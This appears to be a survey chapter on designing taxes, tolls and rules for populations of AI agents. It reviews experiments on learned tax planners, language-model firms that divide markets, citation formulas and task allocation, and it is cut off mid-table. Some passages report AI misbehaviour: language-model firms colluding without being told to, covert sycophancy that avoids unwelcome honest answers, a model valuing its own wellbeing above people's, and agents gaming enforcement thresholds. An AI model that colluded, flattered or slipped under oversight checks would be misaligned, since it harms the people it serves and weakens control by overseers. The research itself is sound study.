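Economists can solve models of savers because they write down every household's budget, preferences and odds. People who deploy AI agents rarely have such a complete description, so most experiments search by trial and error. A program proposes a rule, simulated agents adapt to it, and the program keeps whichever rule works best. This can show that one rule is better than another, but solving the planner's problem is harder because it requires finding the best of all the rules the planner could impose. A rule may also succeed only because it suits the habits of the particular agents in the experiment.

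### Training workers and a tax planner together

The best-known early experiment is *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), from the research arm of the software company Salesforce. In its small game world, four agents collect wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for money. Some agents earn more per house than others. A planner sets income tax rates for seven brackets at the start of each of ten tax years, and all agents get an equal share of the revenue. The agents and the planner are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, each agent to raise its own after-tax utility and the planner to raise the product of total income and equality (one minus the Gini index of income).

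Training the workers and the planner at the same time is unstable because each changes the problem the other is learning to solve. If the workers have not yet adapted to a high tax, the planner observes only the harm it does and never learns how they would have adapted. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the workers without taxes first, then gradually raised the highest permitted rate from 10 to 100 percent.

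Their main baseline is a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez derived in 2001. It sets the tax rate on an extra unit of income, for someone who earns $z$, at

$$T'(z) = \frac{1-G}{1-G+a\,e}.$$

Here $G$ is the average welfare weight of people who earn more than $z$, relative to the whole population, and $a$ describes how incomes are distributed around $z$. The elasticity $e$ is the percentage by which income rises when people can keep 1 percent more of each extra unit they earn. With $G=0.25$, $a=1.5$ and $e=0.5$, the rate is 50 percent. If people respond much more strongly, with $e=3$, the rate falls to 14 percent.

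The learned taxes beat the Saez schedule by 16 percent on the product of equality and income. Compared with no taxes, they raised equality by 47 percent and lowered total income by 11 percent. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) extended the experiment in a second paper, also called *The AI Economist*, where the lead over Saez on the same measure was about 12 percent with four agents and 8.6 percent with ten. They also trained planners to raise average utility with extra weight on low earners, which they call utilitarian although it doesn't weigh everyone equally. On that measure, the lead was about 8 percent with four agents and 2 percent with ten.

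Part of the lead comes from a price effect that the Saez formula leaves out because it treats each person's income as independent of what the others do. When the planner raises a rate that only the most skilled builder pays, this builder buys less wood and stone. The prices of these materials fall, and the least skilled agents, who live by selling them, earn less. A regression on the simulated incomes gives an elasticity of about 0.87, but the formula works best with a value of about 3, and Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the difference to interactions between agents. They used the best-performing value for the baseline, so the learned taxes were compared with a strong version of the formula.

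Zheng and colleagues also tested their method in a simpler economy, where 100 workers each make one decision and don't trade. The Saez formula gives the optimum there, and the learned taxes match it. The program therefore solved a planner's problem in that economy, though it was a Ramsey problem in which tax revenue also moves income between people. Nobody has computed the optimum for the game with trade, so we know only that the learned schedule there does better than the baselines.

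According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the ranking of the schedules also depends on the choice of welfare measure and on the simulation including every way agents could respond. Among the baselines, for example, the Saez schedule always scored higher than the American federal schedule on weighted utility, but often scored lower on equality times income, especially with ten agents. The agents found a response that the standard formula ignores. Where tax rates were lower on high incomes, they earned a lot one year and little the next, and so paid less tax than they would have on a steady income.

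### Language models as workers and planner

In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) used language models for both the workers and the planner. Their main experiments have 100 workers, all played by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. Each worker has an hourly wage drawn from American census data and a written biography, such as that of a teacher who sees taxes as a civic duty or a founder who feels that taxes punish success. The worker then chooses how many hours per week to work. Another copy of the model plays the planner, which is given the distribution of incomes and utilities and the best tax schedule so far. Once per tax year, the planner can move each tax rate by up to 20 percentage points.

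Nobody retrains the models during the experiment. They improve only because their prompts contain a record of what happened before, and the prompts also supply much of the reasoning. One example prompt states that cutting hours lowered a worker's utility and that the worker should therefore work more.

The planner has to wait long enough to see the effect of each tax schedule. Workers need about 120 rounds to settle after a tax change. With tax years of 8 rounds, the planner reached 62 percent of the best welfare that Karten and colleagues found, compared with 90 percent for years of 128 rounds. Longer years brought no further gain. Removing the instruction to stay with schedules that had worked from the planner's prompt lowered the result from 85 to 63 percent. With GPT-4o in place of Llama, the simulation reached 98 percent.

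In the main comparison, taxes set by the planner, a language model, raised measured welfare by 93 percent over actual American rates, while a schedule that Karten and colleagues label "Saez" raised it by 114 percent. The label is misleading because that schedule didn't come from Saez's formula. They couldn't estimate a single elasticity for the seven brackets, so they tried changes to the planner's schedule and kept the best one. Since this search found a better schedule, the planner hadn't found the best one. In a version with three brackets, they could use the formula, again starting from the planner's schedule, and the result also did better than the planner's. The abstract nevertheless describes the planner's results as an improvement on Saez solutions.

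Even without a formula, the planner achieved about four fifths of the gain that the search found. But the percentages are hard to interpret, because measured welfare can rise when a worker becomes worse off. The measure divides each worker's utility by its pre-tax income to give the poor more weight, and workers choose how much they earn. If a worker with an income of 100 and a utility of 10 cuts its hours, so that its income falls to 50 and its utility to 8, its contribution to welfare rises from 0.10 to 0.16. Pre-tax incomes stayed fairly stable in the run that Karten and colleagues show, so this may have had little effect there.

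In the seven-bracket version, a worker also loses utility if the model playing that worker rates the taxes as a poor fit for the worker's biography. Karten and colleagues set this penalty so that one badly placed bracket reduces a worker's utility by about half. Some of the 93 percent may therefore come from taxes that match the workers' stated opinions rather than from making workers richer or less tired.

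The workers also affect one another only through the tax revenue they share. Each worker's income is its wage times its hours, whatever the others do, and no worker can raise prices or lengthen queues for the rest. The planner therefore redistributes income but has no externalities to correct except those that the taxes create.

Karten and colleagues also let workers elect the planner each year. With three workers, two of them kept electing each other, and the third had about a quarter less utility. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare swung with the tax schedule. Some elected planners did better than the fixed schedule, but a majority vote doesn't guarantee that the next one will.

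### Fines for firms that divide a market

AI agents can divide a market between them even if nobody tells them to. In 2024, Lin and colleagues had two language models run competing firms that sold the same two products. The firms chose how much to produce, and prices fell as total output rose, which economists call Cournot competition. Each firm tended to concentrate on one product. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) used this game to test a rule against collusion.

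The rule is a public "governance graph". It lists the standings a firm can have (active, warned, fined or suspended) and the events that move it from one to another. An ordinary program, not a language model, checks for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product. A firm first gets a warning. Fines of 35, 75 and finally 100 percent of a round's profit can follow, and then suspension. A firm that returns to balanced production can regain its active standing. Both firms see their standing in the prompt every round.

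Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran 90 games under each of three regimes, with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash playing against themselves and one another:

| Regime | Average collusion level (0 to 4) | Games with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written ban in the prompt | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Governance graph | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The written ban had no penalties and made little difference. When GPT-5 Mini played against itself, collusion was higher with the ban than without it. The governance graph worked in all six pairings, but it relied on enforcement as well as threats. The program had to intervene in 81 of the 90 games and imposed 427 fines in total.

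The collusion level measures how firms divide production, which is a poor guide to welfare in this game. We can see this with the demand and costs that Lin and colleagues used. The price of a product is 100 minus half of total output, and a unit costs one firm 40 and the other 50. Each firm has the lower cost for a different product. For one product, this gives:

| Outcome | Output of the two firms | Price | Consumers' gain | Profits | Total |
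|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm maximises its own profit | 46.7 and 26.7 | 63.3 | 1,344 | 1,444 | 2,789 |
| The firms maximise joint profit | 60 and 0 | 70.0 | 900 | 1,800 | 2,700 |
| A frequent split in Lin and colleagues' games | 80 and 5 | 57.5 | 1,806 | 1,438 | 3,244 |

Consumers' gain is what buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay. The lower two outcomes both count as severe collusion, because one firm makes nearly everything. But with a split of 80 and 5, consumers pay less than when the firms compete, and the total gain is the highest of the three. Output is larger and the cheaper firm produces most of it, as a planner would want. A rule that moved these firms from 80 and 5 to the competitive outcome would reduce measured collusion but make consumers worse off.

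Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report that total profits were 16 percent lower under the governance graph than without a rule. Fines account for some of the drop, and the figure doesn't measure whether consumers gained. The experiment is good evidence that enforced penalties change how language models behave where a written ban does not. It doesn't solve a planner's problem, because they compared only a small set of candidate rules and had no welfare measure to maximise.

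Their theory of deterrence does help set the size of a fine. Collusion stops paying once the expected penalty at least equals the extra profit. With the numbers above, joint profit maximisation earns each firm an extra 356 per round across both products. A fine of 35 percent of a firm's profit would be 630, which deters the firm only if the chance of being fined is above 56 percent.

### Choosing whom an AI search engine cites

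A rule can also shape behaviour by how it divides something agents compete for. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) studies search engines that write an answer and cite some of the pages it draws on. The rule is the formula that divides the citations among publishers. The publishers are simple simulated agents, not language models. Each one rewrites its page whenever this raises its payoff, which is its share of the citations minus a penalty for departing from what it originally wanted to publish.

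The shares always add up to one, so the publishers' combined payoff is one minus the total cost of their rewriting. Rewriting to attract citations therefore only lowers that payoff, since any share one publisher gains is lost by others. Users may still benefit if the rewriting makes pages more relevant. Dekel and colleagues measure users' welfare by how well the answer fits the question and how well the cited pages fit the answer, with adjustable weights on the two.

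Dekel and colleagues find that a rule that gives all citations to the page closest to the answer can leave publishers rewriting forever, because some of these games have no equilibrium. A smoother rule, which gives closer pages a larger share, usually lets publishers settle in simulations but doesn't guarantee it. Among the rules they study, they can prove convergence only for a narrow family of linear formulas. The rules that let publishers settle don't always produce the highest welfare, and different welfare objectives favour different formulas. This work is closer to a planner's problem than the collusion experiment is, because it states whose welfare it aims to raise and searches for the mechanism that raises it most. The search covers only a few families of formulas, so a better rule may exist outside them.

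### Rules written by language models

In all of these experiments except *LLM Economist*, people decided what form the rule would take and a program or a person filled in the numbers. *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (Huh and Mohapatra, 2025) lets a language model change the rules of a game in words. This designer and the two players are all versions of Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google. The designer can add statements to one or both players' prompts and change how many rounds they talk before acting, but it can't change the payoffs.

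Its hardest task was the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or stay on course. Each does best by staying while the other swerves, and both do worst if neither swerves. In each of the two stable outcomes, one driver stays and the other swerves, so the players have to agree on who does which. Letting them talk for several rounds didn't solve this, and neither did an untrained designer. After Huh and Mohapatra trained the designer on the task, the players consistently reached a stable outcome.

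The trained designer made only very small changes, which is plausible for this game. If both drivers read that A will stay on course and B will swerve, neither gains by doing anything else. But Huh and Mohapatra asked for a stable outcome, not the highest total payoff. Suppose each driver gets 0 in a crash and 3 if both swerve, while if only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. The designer's target gives the two drivers 5 in total, whereas they would get 6 if both swerved. A planner would prefer that both swerve, but words alone might not achieve this, because each driver would gain by staying on course if the other swerved.

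In another test, Huh and Mohapatra used the prisoner's dilemma, a game where both players do better if they cooperate but each gains by cheating. They told one player to aim for the stable outcome and the other for an efficient one. With training and a designer, the players cooperated. They also mostly cooperated without a designer when each knew the other's aim, so it's hard to tell how much the designer's rules contributed.

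In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed a still untested design in which language models draft, attack and revise the rules of an open network, using written criticism in place of a gradient. When an attack succeeds, another model explains which clause allowed it, and the explanation guides the next draft. They propose evaluating the method by recording the attacks and revisions, then comparing how much agents can gain by cheating, and whether they still want to take part, before and after the revisions.

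### Language models that decide each case

An operator could also have a language model make every decision instead of following a rule. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested how well 20 models allocate tasks among 12 smaller language models of very different ability. The tasks were questions from reading and mathematics tests. Fairness is one minus the Gini index of the number of tasks each recipient gets, and efficiency is correct answers relative to the cost of producing them. The overall score is the product of the two, averaged over 63 sequences of 50 tasks.

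Shi and colleagues compared the models with some very simple rules:

| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: one of the most efficient recipients so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the best model | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5-High, the lowest-scoring model | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

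Two one-line rules beat every model, and random choice would have ranked sixth among the 20. But a third simple rule, which picked from the six most efficient recipients, scored 17.01 and did worse than every model.

The models concentrated the work on a few recipients without reliably picking the best ones. This description fits the figures better than Shi and colleagues' conclusion that most models favour efficiency over equality. All 20 models were less fair than random choice, but even the most efficient reached only 69.46, little more than half of what the efficiency rule achieved. GPT-5-High was half as fair as random choice and only 31 percent more efficient. One reason for the unreliable choices is that some models gave more weight to each recipient's initial ability rating than to its actual results. Shi and colleagues also showed the models only the three most recent rounds, which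 may have put them at a disadvantage against rules that use running totals.

The prompt clearly affected the allocations. When Shi and colleagues limited DeepSeek-V3 to a one-sentence explanation, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and its efficiency rose. In the ten models they tested for this, threatening a penalty for inequality raised fairness by 0.08 on average and lowered efficiency by 6.26. Appeals to fairness as a value had a much weaker effect. An operator who wants a particular balance between fairness and efficiency would therefore do better to write it into a rule that a program applies, like the simple heuristics, than to rely on a model's judgement in each case.

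### Testing a rule on new agents

A planner's solution is useful only if it still works when the agents differ somewhat from those in the model. Karten and colleagues tested their tax schedules on the same kind of simulated workers that the planner had used to find them. They also compared language models by how well the whole simulation performed with each one, but this doesn't show how a schedule tuned on Llama would work for workers running on GPT-4o.

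Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues were more careful. They compared a few candidate rules in pilot games, checked the best ones on a second family of models, and fixed the rule before running the games they report, so they couldn't pick a rule because it happened to do well in those games. They mention only two model families in the first stages of this search, so the rule may not have been tried on the third before the reported games. The game was the same throughout, and they warn that firms could learn to stay just below the program's thresholds.

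Huh and Mohapatra paired players from separate training runs and gave them the designer's statements for the game of Chicken. The players still reached the intended outcome, even when one had no special training. But all of them were versions of the same underlying model, so this was an easier test than one using a population of models from several companies.

The populations are also small, from two firms to 100 workers, and Lee and colleagues describe economic simulations with language models in general as small and constrained. These experiments used language models from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models may find ways around rules that these ones obeyed.

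In the oldest and most demanding test, Zheng and colleagues tried a tax schedule from their 2020 simulation on people, who played a version of the game in groups of four for real money. They didn't retrain the planner, but they divided the income limits of the tax brackets by three because people earned less than the simulated agents. They also note that schedules from planners that behaved more randomly had worked less well with people, which suggests they tried several before choosing one.

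In the 111 games that Zheng and colleagues kept for analysis, the learned schedule did better than no taxes and better than American federal rates. It was about as good as the Saez schedule on equality times income, and better on utility weighted towards people with less money. Zheng and colleagues describe this schedule as only competitive with Saez in the simulation too, so the experiment with people didn't test the 16 percent lead from their main comparison. Some participants blocked others' access to wood and stone or trapped them in corners, and this hostile play added to the large differences between games. The human version had no trading, because Zheng and colleagues couldn't find an interface that people could use quickly enough. In the main simulation, part of the learned taxes' advantage over Saez had come from their effect on trade.

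## When the agents' objectives are not measures of welfare

In the saving economy, we can use the same utility function to predict what a household does, because the household maximizes its expected utility, and to measure how well it fares, because the planner adds up those same utilities. An AI agent may behave just as predictably, but its objective comes from a developer's training and a principal's instructions. An agent that learned in training to complete as many steps as possible could send far more requests than its principal can use. We could predict those requests from the agent's objective without knowing whether they benefited anyone.

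### What private optimality no longer cancels

Let $u(x,X)$ be an agent's true payoff when its request rate is $x$ and the average rate is $X$, and let $d(x,X)$ be the objective the agent pursues. If identical agents all send slightly more requests, the true payoff per agent changes by $u_x + u_X$, where subscripts denote partial derivatives. Each agent chooses $x$ so that $d_x = 0$. If $u$ and $d$ are the same function, $u_x$ is also zero, and only the externality $u_X$ remains. In the two-period saving economy, the same cancellation left only the price effects of a small change in saving.

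If the two functions differ, nothing makes $u_x$ zero. Subtracting $d_x$, which is zero, gives

$$\frac{dW}{dx} = \underbrace{(u_x - d_x)}_{\text{agent's own error}} + \underbrace{u_X}_{\text{externality}}.$$

The error can be larger than the externality, and it can have the opposite sign.

In the request example, the true payoff is $x - \tfrac12x^2 - xX$, the best common rate is 1/3, and a toll of 1/3 per request achieves it. Now suppose agents value their first request at 1.5, although it is worth only 1 to their principals. Without a toll, each agent sets $1.5 - x - X = 0$, so each sends 0.75. In the table, the operator returns any tolls in equal shares.

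| | Rate | Payoff by the agents' objective | True payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No toll | 0.750 | 0.281 | −0.094 |
| Old toll of 1/3 | 0.583 | 0.365 | 0.073 |
| Planner adds up the agents' objectives | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Toll of 5/6 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.167 |

Without a toll, the principals do worse than if nobody used the service. The old toll helps, but it corrects only for delay. The right toll is 5/6, which is 1/3 for the delay that a request causes others at the optimum plus 1/2 for the agent's own error.

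A planner who mistakes the agents' objective for welfare maximises $1.5x - 1.5x^2$ and sets a rate of 1/2. The planner calculates a payoff of 0.375, three times the true figure, and would count a further cut to 1/3 as a loss. More computing power would not expose the mistake, because the program already maximises its function correctly and the error is in the choice of function.

Errors in the other direction can offset the externality. If agents value the first request at only 0.5, they send 0.25 without a toll, and the true payoff is 0.156, higher than the 0.125 that agents with the correct objective get without one. Adding the old toll would cut the rate to 0.083 and the payoff to 0.073. These agents need a subsidy of 1/6, even though every request they send delays the others.

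To predict what a toll does, the solvers for the saving economy must be changed to solve the agents' problem with $d$ and then evaluate the resulting behaviour with $u$ in a separate calculation. Nuño and Moll's quick test for an efficient equilibrium also becomes unreliable, because it uses the agents' own value function. Agents who valued the first request at 2/3 would send exactly 1/3 without any toll, but the test would still show an uncorrected externality and imply that they send too much.

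### Whose welfare should count

The example counted only the principals' welfare. This is the natural starting point, since the agents work for them, but it leaves out anyone else the requests affect. Suppose each request also imposes a cost of 0.1 on an outsider, perhaps a website that has to answer it. The best rate then falls to 0.3, and the right toll rises to 0.9, made up of 0.5 for the error, 0.3 for delay and 0.1 for the outsider.

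It is harder to decide whether the agents themselves should count. Suppose each request gives an agent a benefit of its own, in addition to its principal's, equal to the extra 0.5 in the agent's objective. If the planner gives this benefit a weight $w$, the best rate is $(1 + 0.5w)/3$, which is 1/3 if the benefit counts for nothing and 1/2 if it counts in full. So the planner who commanded 1/2 made a mistake only if the agents have no welfare of their own, or if their objective doesn't measure it.

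Evidence about what agents choose can't settle $w$. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (*AI Revealed Preferences*, 2026) think that language models' preferences may support claims about AI welfare, but they define a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, which lets them study preferences without asking whether models feel anything. If a planner counted agents' satisfaction, a developer could raise total welfare by training agents to be easily satisfied or by running more copies.

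Even if we agreed on who counts, we would still have to decide how much weight the planner gives each of them. In the saving economy, all households start out identical, and each would choose equal, utilitarian weights before knowing its luck. AI agents have no such common starting point, because developers and principals choose the agents' objectives. A principal also chooses how many agents to run, so equal weight per agent would give a company with a thousand copies a thousand times the influence of a person with one. The scale of an agent's objective is also arbitrary, since doubling all its payoffs doubles its contribution to the planner's sum without changing its choices.

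Counting principals instead of agents solves the problem of copies, but principals such as a hospital and a hobbyist didn't start out identical either. Adding up what each would pay for a request favours whoever has more money. *Optimal Taxation with Behavioral Agents* (Farhi and Gabaix, 2020) calls the social welfare function a "social construct", which data on choices can't reveal, and suggests trying different welfare weights and comparing the outcomes. An operator could do the same, and would at least learn which decisions depend on the weights.

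### How stable language models' preferences are

Stable objectives would make agents easier to predict, even if they measured nobody's welfare. The best-known evidence that language models have them comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which the model would prefer. They then fitted a normally distributed utility to each outcome, with its own mean $m$ and variance $v$. The chance that a model picks outcome A over outcome B is then

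$$N\!\left(\frac{m_A-m_B}{\sqrt{v_A+v_B}}\right),$$

with $N$ for the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by one and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model picks the better outcome 84 percent of the time.

This formula fitted larger models better. The largest had cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A) in fewer than 1 percent of triples. In open-ended questions, they named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time. But Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Coherent preferences can therefore still be a terrible basis for a planner's sum of utilities.

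*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) objects that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices proves little. The researchers wrote seven versions of 100 of the statements, from least to most desirable. A model that prefers a statement to some alternative should also prefer a more desirable version of that statement to the same alternative. When models compared two versions directly, they picked the better one 97 percent of the time. But when they compared each version with 30 unrelated statements, only 59.5 percent of the resulting curves rose or stayed level throughout as the statement improved, and the best model reached 80.1 percent.

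That test is strict, because one small dip fails a whole curve, and most of the curves did follow a clear trend. The studies disagree more seriously about scale. GPT-5.4 Mini was more coherent than the full GPT-5.4, with or without reasoning, and reasoning helped more than size did. But Wang and colleagues found that cycles became rarer in more capable models, as Mazeika and colleagues had. These results can both hold, since a model can rank a fixed list consistently and still respond erratically when someone changes the items.

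For a planner, it matters more whether stated preferences predict what agents do. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models, and these predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. Texts written for an outcome the model ranked highly beat those written for a low-ranked one 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to do well produced the better text 76.8 percent of the time.

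The models did, however, write worse texts when winning would fund something plainly harmful than when the prompt mentioned no outcome. *Value Leakage* (2026) also reports that models' persistence in a task leading to a donation depended on who would receive the donation. So values can affect effort, but a questionnaire ranking doesn't reliably predict when they will.

Choices in games show a similar pattern. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimated the weight that three mid-sized language models put on their own payoff, a partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. The models weighted their own and the partner's money about equally in simple one-off choices, but the weight on the partner's payoff was close to zero in three games about shared funds, risks and resources.

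A low contribution to a shared fund might mean that an agent doesn't care about its partner, or that it fails to look beyond the current round. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated preferences together with several kinds of error, such as planning only a short way ahead, repeating the last move and choosing at random. A model fitted to one game kept some predictive value in the others, so behaviour in strategic settings has some stable structure. However, the partner always followed a fixed rule stated in the prompt, which is much easier to plan around than a population of other learning agents.

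### Objectives that track a measure

Agents can also learn to pursue something that only partly measures what their principals want. Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose between tasks and then do the one they chose. The models preferred questions where an answer could help a lot, but strongly avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. By the fitted scores, a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven. Wang and colleagues call this avoidance covert sycophancy. One possible cause is training on people's ratings, because people may rate pleasant answers more highly than useful ones.

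Some preferences were harder to explain by training. Models avoided long tedious tasks more than long creative ones, and this tendency was stronger in more capable models. They preferred professional and technical work to real estate tasks. Their favourite questions were those Wang and colleagues had built from what models write when free to write anything. If agents could choose jobs on a platform, such preferences might help predict which jobs would go undone, but those jobs could be just as valuable to the people who posted them.

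The planner's objective can also contain a proxy for welfare. In the allocation test by Shi and colleagues, a recipient's welfare is the number of tasks it gets, because tasks stand for work opportunities. But the recipients are small language models, and nothing suggests that another mathematics question makes one of them better off. The rule that spreads tasks evenly still gets the highest score, although the efficiency rule produces about three times as many correct answers for the same cost.

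### Taxing people who make mistakes

Economists who study taxes on cigarettes or sugary drinks have faced the split between behaviour and welfare for a long time. Farhi and Gabaix give each person a decision utility, which determines what the person buys, and an experienced utility, which measures how the person actually fares. In the simplest case, where both are in units of money, a person's error is the difference between the two marginal utilities:

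$$\tau^{I} = U_s'(c) - U'(c),$$

with $U_s$ for decision utility and $U$ for experienced utility. The error and the externality enter the formula for the best tax in the same way. If everyone is alike and notices the tax in full, the best tax is simply their sum, which is why the toll above was $\tfrac12+\tfrac13 = \tfrac56$.

One of their examples is a smoker who buys a pack a day and ignores \$10.50 of the future harm from each pack. If the price rises by a dollar, the smoker pays about a dollar more a day but smokes 0.14 packs less, which avoids \$1.47 of the ignored harm. The smoker therefore gains 47 cents a day from a price increase that would make a rational buyer worse off.

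Farhi and Gabaix's approach answers much of the worry about incoherent preferences, because it doesn't assume that people maximise anything. It needs a demand function, which gives what people buy at each price, and the only condition on that function is that people spend their budget. An operator could likewise set a toll for agents with contradictory preferences, as long as their response to the toll is predictable.

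#### An outside measure of welfare

An operator can infer the 1.5 in the agents' objective from their response to a toll, but not the 1 in the true payoff. Agents whose requests are worth 1.5 respond exactly as agents who overvalue them do, yet the right toll is 1/2 if the requests are worth 1.5 and 5/6 if they are overvalued. An operator who sets each day's toll to the previous day's average rate, which worked when agents had the correct objective, would reach a rate of 1/2 in both cases.

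An operator also has to know whether heavy users have greater needs or worse objectives before choosing between a toll and a cap. When agents had different needs, a toll was better because it let the more valuable requests through. Suppose instead that all agents have the same needs and a first request is worth 1 to each of them, but half the agents value it at 1.5. The best single toll is 7/12, and the payoff is 0.135, because the mistaken agents still send too much and the others too little. A cap of 1/3 gives the full 0.167. Farhi and Gabaix similarly find that a limit on quantities may do better than a tax when people differ in how much attention they pay to the tax.

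Helou's scheme, in which a principal learns the smallest payment that changes an agent's choice, also depends on an outside measure of welfare. If an agent values an action 0.3 less than its favourite, the principal will pay it to switch to that action only if the principal gains more than 0.3. That is efficient if the agent's 0.3 is a real loss to someone. But if the 0.3 is an accident of training, the switch would raise welfare even if the principal gained only 0.1, and the principal has no reason to pay 0.3 for that.

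Farhi and Gabaix describe three ways to measure people's errors. Researchers can compare choices in a confusing setting with choices in a clear one, ask people what they believe about prices, or build a detailed model of the mistake. Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018) survey such methods in *Behavioral Public Economics* and think that combining them can support policies that are robust to a range of assumptions about behaviour. All three are difficult in practice. They also let a government overrule people's choices, which requires it to understand people's motives and to mean well.

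Other economists prefer to base welfare directly on choices. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* describes an approach by Bernheim and Rangel that assumes no hidden objective behind them. For AI agents, the relevant choices would have to be the principals', since they live with the results. For example, an operator could show principals what a batch of requests achieved and ask whether they would pay for it again.

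The evidence is discouraging for using a language model to estimate what principals want, though it would be cheaper. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested language models that judged offers on behalf of a person whose preferences they had read. An offer's value should be the value of the item minus its price, but the models' judgements didn't fit any consistent set of dollar values. Even consistent judgements might not have matched what the person wanted. People's own ratings have problems too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that raters changed their judgements of how harmful a request was when only its wording changed.

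#### A reliable model of responses

A toll also has to affect behaviour as the operator expects. If agents respond to only half of it, the operator has to charge twice as much, 5/3 instead of 5/6. Zhou and Ackerman's results suggest that operators should measure such responses directly instead of inferring them from stated preferences, since the outcomes that models ranked highly had no effect when offered as rewards.

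The response may change with the policy. Farhi and Gabaix relate this to the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's warning that patterns estimated under one policy may not hold under another. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in simplified medical cases. Four models had to diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. From these decisions and the models' stated probabilities of illness, Yamin and colleagues inferred how much weight each model's decisions gave to avoiding a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral.

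The inferred costs matched 61 to 82 percent of the models' decisions, while the costs that the models reported when asked about the task in general matched 24 to 58 percent. Some decisions were easy to match because the models almost always deferred in some settings. Yamin and colleagues then told the models the correct probability of illness. This should have changed only the models' beliefs, but they also began to act as if deferring were more costly. Predictions that left out this second change had a slightly negative correlation with the actual improvement.

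### Setting the policy directly

An operator that controls every agent doesn't need to know the agents' objectives. If it sets each copy's rate to 1/3, it doesn't matter whether the copies would have chosen 0.5 or 0.75. The planner's problem then contains only the true payoff $u$. The operator still needs a measure of welfare that is independent of those objectives, because without one it can't know that 1/3 is the right rate.

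The operator also has to make sure the agents follow the policy. A rate limit is easy to enforce because the service can apply it whatever the agent tries to do. The service can't use such a limit to determine which offers an agent should accept or what it should tell another agent, so the operator depends on training or instructions for those choices.

Training can change what models prefer. Mazeika and colleagues proposed retraining a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizen assembly, with citizens based on American census data. In their test, the retraining reduced political bias, and the effect carried over to new situations. The assembly also supplies an outside standard, although simulated citizens may not want what real ones do. The effect on stated preferences may not extend to behaviour, because the two were only weakly connected in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment.

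Instructing models to pursue a given objective only partly works. When Yamin and colleagues told models exactly how to weigh missed illnesses, false alarms and deferrals, the models usually moved in the right direction, but some stopped short, some overshot and a minority moved the wrong way. Predictions of the resulting improvement had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvement when they assumed that the models would fully adopt the new weights. The correlation rose to 0.91 when the predictions used the weights the models had actually acted on, but an operator couldn't have known those weights in advance because they come from decisions made after the instruction.

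A partial response may be good enough. An instruction that moved agents only 60 percent of the way from 0.75 to 1/3 would leave them at 0.5 but still capture 84 percent of the possible gain, because welfare is flat near its maximum. But the response can differ between situations. Abels and colleagues told agents to care only about the environment. In the game about a shared risk, the agents' choices implied a weight of 0.985 on the environment, almost exactly as instructed. In the game about a shared resource that can run out, the same instruction produced a weight of 0.423.

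## When AI agents do not respond smoothly or independently

The methods for large populations require that agents are small, that their luck is independent, and that their behaviour shifts gradually with incentives and stays the same in the same situation. Households in the Aiyagari economy meet these four conditions because economists designed them to. Recent experiments suggest that AI agents can violate all four.

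### Twenty agents and sixteen positions

*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) tested whether a population responds gradually. Twenty copies of Claude Opus 4.8 chose among positions numbered 0 to 15 for 18 rounds. Position 0, the overseer's target, paid a bonus $\gamma$. The other payouts rose by $g$ per position to a peak of $12g$ at position 12 and then fell. Agents also earned a dividend of 1 for sharing a position with their neighbours.

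The theory being tested predicted that the population's average distance from the target would be proportional to $Vg/\gamma$, where $V$ is the variance of the agents' positions. A slightly larger bonus would therefore always bring the population slightly closer. The prediction requires agents to stay spread out, so Qian required in advance that $V$ be at least 5.31, a quarter of its value when agents are scattered evenly.

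Qian ran nine combinations of $g$ and $\gamma$ with eight random seeds each. In all 72 runs, $V$ stayed below the minimum. Its highest value was 4.85 and its median was zero. The agents nearly always gathered in one place, and the table shows in how many runs that place was the target.

| Bonus at the target | Peak payout 3 | Peak payout 8.4 | Peak payout 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
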